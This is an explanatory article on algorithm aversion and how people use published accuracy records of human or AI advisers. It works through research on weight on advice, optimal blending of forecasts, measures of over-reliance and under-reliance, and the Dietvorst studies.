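# Algorithm aversion after observed errors and the use of published accuracy records

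## The case for publishing an adviser's accuracy record

An accuracy record is a published account of how often, or by how much, an adviser has been wrong. For example, a university admissions officer has to forecast how well each applicant would do on the course. She has her own reading of the application, a forecast from an AI system, and a page that lists the system's forecasts for past students next to their actual results. Some of those forecasts were close and some missed badly. She expects one applicant to finish at the 70th percentile of the class, but the system's forecast is the 40th. Whoever published the page hoped it would help her decide how far to follow the system.

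The adviser in such a case may be a person or an algorithm, meaning any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast or an answer, from a linear formula to a language model. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how people treat algorithmic advisers. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if it had beaten the human alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. So it is hard to predict whether a page of past errors would lead the admissions officer to follow her system too little, too much or about the right amount.

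### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies that had compared a formula with human experts on the same forecasting problem. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces his conclusion that the formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one of the studies, which numbered 16 to 20 depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the one exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

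One of Meehl's cases shows how crude the winning formulas could be. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each man paroled from three Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many were favourable. The count's predictions of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count made a prediction for every man.

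Nearly all of Meehl's studies concerned success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis, and he did not think they yet supported a strong generalisation. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled a broader set of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%, and the rest were ties. In an earlier tally of the same studies, Grove and Meehl counted 64 wins for the formula, 64 rough draws and 8 wins for the experts, where a win meant a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Because the experts usually had all the formula's information and more, the draws reflect less well on them than they might seem to.

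To judge her own system, the admissions officer needs its record on applicants like hers. An average over a literature is weak evidence about a single adviser, and the 8 studies in which the experts were more accurate had nothing obvious in common that would let her recognise another such case.

Experts were not persuaded. Four decades after Meehl's book, Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still made their predictions by judgement. Meehl's 1986 list of reasons, which Pollock reproduces, includes ignorance of the evidence, fear of losing work to a machine, professional self-image, and a feeling that using an equation treats a person as a thing. A published record could reduce ignorance of the evidence, but it would do little for somebody who fears for her job. Logg and colleagues point out that the belief in a general distrust of algorithms long rested on anecdotes like Meehl's,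 and that the results were mixed when researchers finally tested it.

### The argument in five premises

Publication is the natural remedy if people misjudge advisers because they do not know how good the advisers are. Philosophers have a version of the same problem: Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks which experts a novice should trust, and one obvious answer is to look at their track records. The hope is that a reader of the record will arrive at appropriate reliance, meaning the reliance that minimises her expected error given what she can know at the time. (Reliance is how far her decision follows the adviser, whatever trust she reports.) To get from a published record to that result, the argument needs five premises:

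1. People consult the record.
2. They understand its figures.
3. They carry the figures into their decisions.
4. A visible error lowers their reliance only as far as the error is informative.
5. They can tell which cases the record applies to.

Most experimenters assume that people will consult the record, because they put it on the screen themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, showed participants the model's past forecasts one at a time. Outside an experiment, an admissions officer with forty files to finish by Friday may never open the page where the record is published.

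An average error of 22 percentile points should be judged against the officer's own average error, which she may never have measured. Without that comparison, the figure can sound poor even if her own errors are larger.

People can also understand a figure and still not act on it. An early example is Melton's study, also included in Meehl's review, in which fourteen college counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to depart from it and forecast less accurately than the formula did, although the difference was of only borderline significance. Logg and colleagues cite more recent work in which people preferred to follow an intuition even though they recognised that another judgement was more likely to be correct.

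The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion cast doubt on the premise about visible errors. How much an error should matter depends on what the officer knew before she saw it. Suppose the page says the system misses badly in one case in ten, and she then sees it miss once in ten new cases. She has learned almost nothing, because the published rate already allowed for that miss, so she should rely on the system about the same as before. Six misses in ten would give her good reason to reconsider. The premise requires people to react to the six misses and barely react to the one.

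A single accuracy figure can hide which cases a record applies to. In Burgess's parole study, his count's advantage came from the cases in which it predicted failure. Where it predicted success, the psychiatrists did slightly better on the cases they were willing to predict. A parole board that saw only the overall percentage would not know this. The officer faces the same difficulty with an applicant whose background is unlike that of any student in the record.

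Any of the five premises can fail on its own, and the failures affect reliance differently. An officer who never opens the published record keeps whatever reliance she started with. If a vivid error alarms her, she will rely on the system too little, and if she takes a good overall figure as a guarantee for an unusual applicant, she will rely on it too much. Two failures can also cancel out, leaving her with about the right reliance for bad reasons, which researchers cannot distinguish from success if they measure only her final decision.

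### How experiments measure reliance

Researchers mostly use one of two tasks. In the first, participants choose whose forecasts will decide their pay. Dietvorst and colleagues used a version close to the admissions officer's situation. Participants received eight facts about real business-school students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's percentile in the class. A statistical model built from the same kind of data made forecasts too. Some participants began with 15 unpaid practice cases and learned the true percentile after each. Depending on the group, they saw their own forecasts, the model's, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made a single choice between the model's forecasts and their own for all ten paid cases, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

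This task is useful because it has a right answer. The model earned more on average than the participants did, so a participant who bet on herself was giving up money. However, someone who would move her forecasts almost halfway towards the model's in every case may still choose herself when forced to pick, and the experiment then records a complete rejection. A person may also reject the model either because she distrusts it or because she is overconfident in her own forecasts, and the choice doesn't show which. In one of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues addressed this second problem by offering a choice between the model and another participant.

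The other task asks people to revise an estimate after advice. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The admissions officer's first estimate was the 70th percentile, and the system's forecast was the 40th. If she settles on the 61st, she has moved 9 points out of a possible 30, so her weight on advice is (61 − 70) ÷ (40 − 70) = 0.3, or 30%. The weight would be 0% if she ignored the system and 100% if she adopted its forecast.

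Thirty per cent is close to the weight people usually give advice from other people. Logg and colleagues give a typical range of 30–35% and compare it with 50%, which is generally the best weight for the advice of one randomly chosen person because it averages two estimates of similar quality. The 50% benchmark does not apply to an adviser known to be much better or much worse than oneself, and an accuracy record might reveal such a difference.

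There is some evidence that people use information about an adviser's quality when they make decisions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. People therefore gave more weight to advice that was described as better, but the gap between poor and neutral was small. The descriptions were mostly labels such as "novice" or "expert", or a remark that the advice averaged many people's estimates. They did not list the adviser's mistakes, so the result only partly supports the idea that people would act on a full record.

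An average weight on advice can mislead by hiding differences in how people responded. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated three responses: ignoring the advice, adopting it completely, and compromising. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. An average of 30% could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it completely and the other seven ignoring it. A published record might affect these two groups quite differently. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone moved the right distance, which depends on how accurate the adviser and the first estimate were.

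### What a record can look like

"Accuracy record" can mean at least three things: a summary figure, a list of cases with their outcomes, or a comparison with a human.

A summary figure reduces an adviser's whole record to one number, so the choice of number matters. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10 on the paid forecasts, because it came within 5 percentiles of the actual outcome about 18% of the time. Publishing that figure would make the model look like one that misses four times in five. The model's average absolute error, the mean gap between forecast and outcome regardless of direction, was 22 percentile points. Both figures describe the same forecasts, and neither shows that the model was a better choice than a human forecaster.

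Participants in the practice rounds saw a list of cases with outcomes. Such a list lets a reader look for patterns, such as whether the system does badly on applicants with long work experience. It also shows every miss, and a short list can be unrepresentative. Of the 90 participants in that study who saw both their own forecasts and the model's, 29 saw the model do no better than they did across 15 cases (the number follows from the sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests). For those 29, the record was accurate but misleading about which forecaster was generally better.

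A summary of a model's accuracy is easier to judge alongside human results. Participants' own forecasts would have earned $1.38, compared with $1.78 for the model's, and their average absolute error was 27 points, compared with 22. Beside those figures, the model looks imperfect but worth following. But this comparison requires scoring people on the same cases, and the reader still has to ask which people were scored. Meehl complained that only five of the studies he reviewed scored the experts individually. In Melton's, three of the fourteen counsellors did better than the formula, though by margins small enough to be luck. An admissions officer who reads that the system beats the average officer may well believe it and still conclude that she is one of the few who do better than the system.

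## What appropriate reliance is

How far the admissions officer should follow her system depends partly on how her university lets her use its forecasts. She might have to pick one forecaster for the whole year's applicants, be allowed to combine the system's number with her own on each file, or, if the university wants only a yes or no, have to accept or reject the system's answer. The same accuracy record can justify a different degree of reliance in each situation.

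### Choosing one forecaster for every case

Someone who has to pick one forecaster and stay with it should take the one with the lower expected loss, where loss measures how much a miss harms them. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants this kind of choice. Anyone who knew that the model earned more on average should have bet on it for all ten cases, even though it usually missed the target.

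Which forecaster is better to rely on can depend on how errors are scored. Suppose an erratic forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 40 percentiles the other half, while a steady one is always off by 10. The steady forecaster has the smaller average error, 10 percentiles against 20. But the 2015 experiment paid only for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, so the erratic forecaster would earn about $5 over ten cases and the steady one would earn nothing.

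Whether a participant's reliance was appropriate also depends on the loss she could expect at the time. A participant who had watched the model do no better than she did over 15 practice cases did not know the long-run averages. The experimenters told her that analysts had built the model from data on hundreds of past students, which was a reason not to give 15 cases too much weight. Still, losing money after betting on herself does not by itself make the bet unreasonable.

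### Blending two estimates

When the officer can blend, the question becomes what weight on advice she should aim for. Assume that neither forecaster leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one has overshot says nothing about the other. The error of the blend is then (1 − w) times her error plus w times the system's error, where w is the weight on advice. The blend's expected squared error is smallest when

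w = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

Error variance is the average squared error of an unbiased forecaster. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5, the benchmark for advice from a similar person.

Experiments often report average absolute errors instead of variances. If the two forecasters' errors have similarly shaped distributions, the variances are proportional to the squares of those averages, so the weight can be calculated from them. On one set of student forecasts in the 2015 experiments, people missed by 26.67 percentile points on average and the model by 23.13. The squares are about 711 and 535, so the best weight on the model is 711 ÷ 1,246, or about 0.57. With that weight, an officer who started at the 70th percentile and received advice of 40 would move to about the 53rd. In another of the experiments, on rankings of US states,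 the average errors were 8.45 ranks for people and 4.28 for the model, which gives a weight of about 0.80.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The officer and the model read the same application, and a student who defies that application will surprise them both. If p and a are the standard deviations of the person's and the adviser's errors (the square roots of the variances) and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best weight is

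w = (p² − ρpa) ÷ (p² + a² − 2ρpa)

Two average errors are not enough to compute ρ, so the table below shows results for three possible values. The middle column also assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model, student forecasts | Average error of that blend, in percentile points | Best weight on the model, state rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
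| 0 | 0.57 | 17.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 21.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 23.0 | 1.33 |

As the correlation rises, the better forecaster should get more weight and blending improves accuracy less. At 0.8, the best blend with the student forecasts is barely better than the model alone, which has an error of 23.1. A weight above 1 on the model's forecast can be correct. It means the person's estimate is useful mainly for showing the direction of the shared error, so the best forecast lies beyond the model's, on the side away from the person's. In practice, few people would know the correlation well enough to try this, so the sensible limit would be to adopt the model's forecast.

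Giving the model the wrong weight adds much more error in some tasks than in others. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and people give the model a weight of 30%, close to what they usually give advice from other people. On the student forecasts, their average error would be 22.9 points, compared with a best possible 21.3, and they would still do slightly better than the model alone. On the state rankings, their average error would be about 6.7 ranks, more than 50% higher than the best possible 4.3.

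There is some evidence that professionals misjudge the correlation between an AI's information and their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists working with AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

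### When the person knows something the adviser does not

A blend with a fixed weight treats the officer's estimate as equally informative on every file. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of an AI recommendation depends partly on the information it adds to what the person already has. Likewise, the officer should add to the system's forecast the information she has that the system lacks.

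Suppose she puts two applicants at the 70th percentile and the system puts both at the 40th. For the first, she has only the information the system used, and its forecasts from such files are much more accurate than hers. She should move most or all of the way to 40. For the second, she also knows that he sat his entrance test with a fever. She thinks the fever made him look about 30 points weaker than he is, and she otherwise agrees with the system's forecast. If she is right about the fever, she should stay at 70. A constant weight of 50% would put both applicants at 55, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

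Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice weighting and found that people are prone to it. Their online participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give those predictions a constant weight whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they discouraged participants from averaging at all and asked them to depart from the algorithm's predictions only on the basis of their private information, which cut error by 34%.

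*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reports experiments in which asking people for an adjustment based on their private information led to more accurate predictions than asking them for their own forecast. People make random errors when they process the public facts that the algorithm already handles, and their own forecasts include those errors.

Readers of a published accuracy record therefore need more than the average error. A list of the system's inputs would help the officer see that the system already uses the test score but not the fever.

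### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Yes-or-no answers leave no room for blending. Suppose the officer only has to say whether an applicant will finish in the top half of the class. The system is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 applicants:

- In 48 cases both are right.
- In 32 cases the system is right and she is wrong.
- In 12 cases she is right and the system is wrong.
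- In 8 cases both are wrong.

They disagree in 44 cases, and the system is right in 32 of those, or about 73%. If she has no other way to tell when the system is right, she should switch to its answer every time they disagree, which makes her right 80% of the time overall.

Following an adviser only as often as it is right can make a person less accurate than always following it. If the adviser is right 80% of the time and she switches to its answer in a random 80% of their disagreements, she is right in 76 cases out of 100 rather than 80, because most of the answers she keeps are wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that if a person cannot tell the adviser's good answers from its bad ones, her expected accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of answers she follows, provided the adviser is better than chance. If she follows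 a 70%-accurate adviser 70% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer, she is right in 58% of cases, compared with 70% if she always follows it.

The officer should sometimes keep her own answer if she has a usable clue to when she is right. Suppose she feels sure in a quarter of cases and is right in 90% of them, but is right in only half of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 60%. When she feels sure and the system disagrees, the system is right only 31% of the time, so she should keep her answer. When she feels unsure, the system is right in 80% of disagreements, so she should switch. She would then be right in 82.5% of all cases, more often than the system alone.

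Overriding an adviser more often can improve accuracy only up to a point. Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone who overrides at least a fifth of a 90%-accurate adviser's answers cannot be more accurate than the adviser, even if she catches all its mistakes.

### What one more error should change

All these calculations treat the adviser's accuracy as known. In practice the officer estimates it from a record, and each new case should change her estimate. If the record is 90 correct answers out of 100 and she then sees an error, it becomes 90 out of 101, and her estimate falls from 90% to 89.1%. If the record is 9 out of 10, the same error makes it 9 out of 11, and her estimate falls to 81.8%. Some loss of trust after an error is therefore rational, but it should be smaller when the record is longer.

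This arithmetic holds only if the new case resembles the old ones and the adviser hasn't changed. If the supplier replaced the model last week, the old record deserves less weight and a new error more.

A lower estimate need not change the decision. At 81.8%, the system is still far more accurate than an officer who is right 60% of the time, so she should still switch to its answer whenever they disagree. It would take six errors in a row to bring the estimate below 60% if the record started at 9 out of 10, and 51 if it started at 90 out of 100.

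Nearly every numerical forecast misses by some amount, so a user learns from a miss only to the extent that it is larger than she expected. If she knows that a model's average error is 23 points, a 23-point miss should barely change her view of it. Someone who expected misses of about 5 points learns a good deal from the same miss and should sharply revise her estimate of the model's accuracy.

To show bias, an experimenter therefore needs more than a fall in trust after an error. The experimenter also needs evidence that trust fell further than the accuracy record justified, or that people switched to a forecaster who was still likely to be less accurate.

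### Scoring reliance by who turned out to be right

Much of the research on AI advice uses a different standard. Schemmer and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes the corresponding errors as over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

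The officer who has no further clue and switches in every disagreement is doing as well as she can. She still accepts 20 wrong answers in 100 cases, and this measure counts each one as over-reliance. In 8 of the 20, she had given the same wrong answer before she saw the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares how several scoring schemes treat such cases. The traditional scheme counts those 8 as over-reliance even though the advice didn't change her answer, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues leaves them out.

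That scheme replaces the simple counts with two ratios, and *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives their formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where she began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, among those where she began right and the advice was wrong. Our officer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. She could raise her self-reliance score by keeping some of her answers at random, but she would then get more cases wrong.

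Schoeffer and colleagues run into the same problem. They suggest calling it over-reliance when a person follows an adviser more often than the adviser is right, and under-reliance when she follows it less often. Under these definitions, someone who always follows a 70%-accurate adviser is over-relying, although they themselves prove that she can do no better unless she can spot its mistakes.

The outcome-based measure is still useful. It requires only the answers, not assumptions about what people believed, and it counts errors that can do harm even when they were reasonable, such as a doctor accepting a wrong diagnosis. If a new display reduces both kinds of error, it has improved decisions. Where people can check the advice themselves, accepting a wrong answer is a failure to check. But researchers go wrong when they treat the count as evidence of a bias without asking whether anyone could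 have told the good advice from the bad.

### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers coded following incorrect AI advice as "automation bias" and rejecting correct AI advice as "algorithm aversion". Automation bias appeared in 3.9% of trials for cadets and 9.0% for the public, while the rates of algorithm aversion were 44.4% and 45.1%.

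The advice was correct in four of the eight versions that participants could receive, so it was right about half the time if those versions came up equally often. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. If a cadet that accurate made errors independently of the advice, she would be right in 77% of their disagreements and should never switch to the advice. The study would still code her as averse to algorithms whenever the advice she turned down was correct. The public got only 52% right in practice, so they would be right in about half of their disagreements with the advice, and switching would make little difference to their accuracy.

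The cadets may have been less accurate than this in the test itself, since the practice rounds had no time limit. They also did not know that half the advice was wrong. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, so participants who believed the first description had some reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, so some of the rejections were avoidable mistakes. But participants could misjudge a wing tip under time pressure without being averse to algorithms. They changed their answers about as often after AI advice as after advice from a human analyst, which is evidence against a particular dislike of algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

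Another problem is that many of the cadets counted as rejecting the advice had probably agreed with it from the start and had nothing to change. The published percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, roughly the number of all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of those, and the study codes 229 trials as algorithm aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right at least half the time, they could have disagreed with correct advice in at most about 130 trials.

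### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and who knows how often each answer is right in such circumstances. She can still be wrong, so people are measured against her performance rather than against perfect accuracy.

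The measure then divides a person's shortfall from this ideal into two parts. Reliance loss is what she loses by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. Both are in units of payoff, so a departure from the ideal that barely lowers her payoff adds little to either loss.

The officer who is sometimes sure of herself shows why the division matters. Ideally, she switches only when she feels unsure, which is in about 85% of disagreements, and is right 82.5% of the time. If she switches in every disagreement, she over-relies and her accuracy drops to 80%, with the whole drop due to reliance loss. If she switches in a random 85% of disagreements, her level of reliance is exactly appropriate, but she is right only 77% of the time because of discrimination loss. An experimenter who measured only how often she followed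 the system would prefer random switching, even though it makes her less accurate than always switching.

Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that correcting this would have helped them very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker with hindsight, which exaggerates this discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

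Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy figure had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heat map explaining its answer, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the figure about how the AI's answers related to the truth. This can be only part of the explanation, because the figure was the same for every review, so nobody could have told from it alone which answers were wrong.

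## Algorithm aversion after seen errors

An admissions officer who reads through a list of a system's past forecasts sees its mistakes one at a time. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, and named the response algorithm aversion. Dzindolet and colleagues had reported something similar in 2002. People working on a visual detection task said they thought better of automated aids than of human ones, but they were more likely to disregard the automated aids.

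### Five studies, two forecasting tasks

Study 1 used the student forecasts and the payment rule described earlier, with 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The control group had 91 members, and the groups that saw their own practice results, the model's, or both had 90 each. The later studies varied this design:

- In Study 2 (206 people), everyone saw both forecasters and the pay varied. Some participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, some earned it for each forecast within 20, and for the rest the bonus depended on their average absolute error.
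- In Study 3a (410 people, recruited online), participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011. They had five facts about each state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice states they made a single paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and $0.15 less for each rank of error.
- Study 3b repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people.
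- Study 4 (354 people) went back to the student forecasts, but the human alternative was now a stranger. The researchers matched each participant with somebody from Study 1, showed the participant exactly what that person had seen in practice, and offered a choice between that person's forecasts and the model's.

In every study, every group would have earned more on average by betting on the model. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student forecasts and 90–97% larger on the airline rankings. Betting on the human instead of the model cost an average of $0.40 in Study 1, $0.68 in Study 2 and $0.41 in Study 4. In the airline studies, where participants could earn at most $1, it cost an average of $0.17 and $0.20. Individual outcomes varied, however. In Study 1 the difference between the human and model bonuses had a standard deviation of $1.52, so many participants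 would have earned as much or more from their own forecasts.

### What people chose

Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who chose the model in Studies 1 and 3b. The table shows those counts beside the confidence ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues collected, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Results seen in practice | Chose the model, Study 1 | Confidence in model / in self, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b | Confidence in model / in self, Study 3b |
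| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 / 2.70 | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 / 2.47 | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 / 2.60 | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 / 2.83 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 / 2.66 | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 / 2.90 |

In Study 1 by Dietvorst and colleagues, 64% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. The shares were 57% and 43% in Study 3b, and the drop was also significant in Studies 3a and 4. Seeing their own forecasts miss had no comparable effect on people's willingness to bet on themselves.

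Most participants who had no experience of the model chose it in both tasks, and they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Watching it perform lowered its use, so these participants did not dislike algorithms in general. But more than a third of the people who had seen none of its mistakes bet on themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that seen errors cannot explain those choices.

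The bottom row of the table matters most for anyone who plans to publish a record. A comparison with human results ought to make a model's errors easier to judge. In the groups that saw both forecasters, 610 of 741 people (83%) saw the model make the smaller average error during practice. They were still about as unlikely to choose it as people who had seen the model alone. However, they saw the comparison only one case at a time, without a total of the errors.

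If the participants who chose the model were as good at forecasting as the rest, seeing the model perform in the practice cases appears to have lowered the average bonus in Study 1 by about $0.16, or roughly a tenth.

In Study 2, the same aversion appeared under all three payment rules, so the result did not depend on the demanding 5-percentile target. The aversion was strongest among people who earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles, although the difference from the 5-percentile group fell just short of significance (p = .059). People with the easier target had about the same confidence in the model as the other participants (2.84 compared with 2.73) but more confidence in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67). Choosing one's own forecasts over the model's therefore partly reflects how good people think they are at the task.

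Overconfidence in oneself can't be the whole explanation, because the drop also appeared in Study 4, where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. They chose the model more often than participants in Study 1 did. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may resist an algorithm more when it would replace their own forecasts, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison across experiments.

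### Whether the loss of confidence was justified

Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the model was less accurate than people had expected. In Study 1, people who had skipped the practice thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so about 18% of the time. People who had watched only the model estimated 28%, and people who had watched both forecasters estimated 37%. The practice cases made people's estimates more accurate, but still too optimistic.

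Participants who saw only the model's performance overestimated their own. They thought their own forecasts would come within 5 percentiles 33% of the time, more often than the model's, but the true figure for people was about 14%. Given that belief, it made sense to bet on their own forecasts. A published record that covers only the system would leave an admissions officer in the same position, with an accurate idea of the system's errors and an inflated idea of her own accuracy.

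The choices of participants who saw both forecasters are harder to defend. On average, they estimated that the model would hit the target 37% of the time and that they themselves would hit it 32% of the time, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. These averages can hide a majority who thought they were better and a minority who thought the model was far better. Participants also gave the estimates after choosing and making ten more forecasts. But people who have just bet on themselves have a motive to rate themselves above the model, so the timing probably doesn't explain why the estimates favoured the model.

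The results of the airline task were similar, except that watching the model made people's estimates of its average error less accurate. In Study 3b, the model missed by about 4.4 ranks on average. People who had skipped the practice guessed 5.1, and those who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.5. The people who had watched judged their own average error almost perfectly, at 8.3 ranks. They therefore believed that the model was better by nearly two ranks, but 58% of them still bet on themselves.

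On another measure in the same study, practice made people's expectations of the model more accurate. Those without practice expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16. The actual number was 6. Among participants who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

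Across the five studies, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. This helps explain how a moderate loss of confidence could change so many choices. In Study 1, people's confidence in the model fell by roughly half a point, from clearly above their confidence in themselves to about the same level, and the share who chose the model fell by 40 percentage points.

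### Weak points in the evidence

Some participants in the groups that saw both forecasters had seen the model forecast less accurately, which gave them a reason to drop it. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them. The effect remained significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in Study 3a, where p was .111. If seeing the model perform made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

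The published test statistics and the counts in the two reanalyses make it possible to work out what these subgroups chose:

| What people saw in practice | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model forecasts | 116 of 181 (64%) | 302 of 528 (57%) |
| Both forecasters, and the model won | 19 of 61 (31%) | 103 of 230 (45%) |
| Both forecasters, and the model tied or lost | 2 of 29 (7%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

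People responded to the accuracy they observed, since hardly anyone who saw the model tie or lose bet on it. But even people who saw it win were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't seen it perform. The difference was 33 percentage points in Study 1 and 12 in Study 3b. If the true effect in Study 3a was also 12 points, a study of that size would have reached significance only about half the time, so its p-value is poor evidence that there was no effect. However, the comparison between these groups isn't fully random, because bad forecasters were more likely to see the model win.

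Dietvorst and colleagues disclose that they ran Study 3b as a replication because similar studies before Study 3a had produced some weaker results, and they wanted to be sure that Study 3a was not a fluke. Study 3b had 1,036 participants and confirmed the effect, which was about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 in Study 1. The 14-point figure is the safer estimate for the airline task. People may have been more forgiving in that task because the model's advantage was much larger, but the two studies also differed in their participants, the payment rule and how many forecasts were at stake.

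Because the choice was all-or-nothing and so many participants were close to indifferent, a small change in opinion could flip many choices. An officer who can adjust her forecast on each file might react to the same errors by giving the system a little less weight.

None of the studies included a flawless model, so strictly speaking they measured the effect of watching a model perform, including both its accurate forecasts and its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to the errors, which is plausible because confidence in the model fell. They do not know whether the effect would persist if an algorithm were many times more accurate than the human. They also conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, but the humans in their studies made different mistakes from the model, and larger ones on average. People also began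 with more confidence in the model, which left more room for it to fall.

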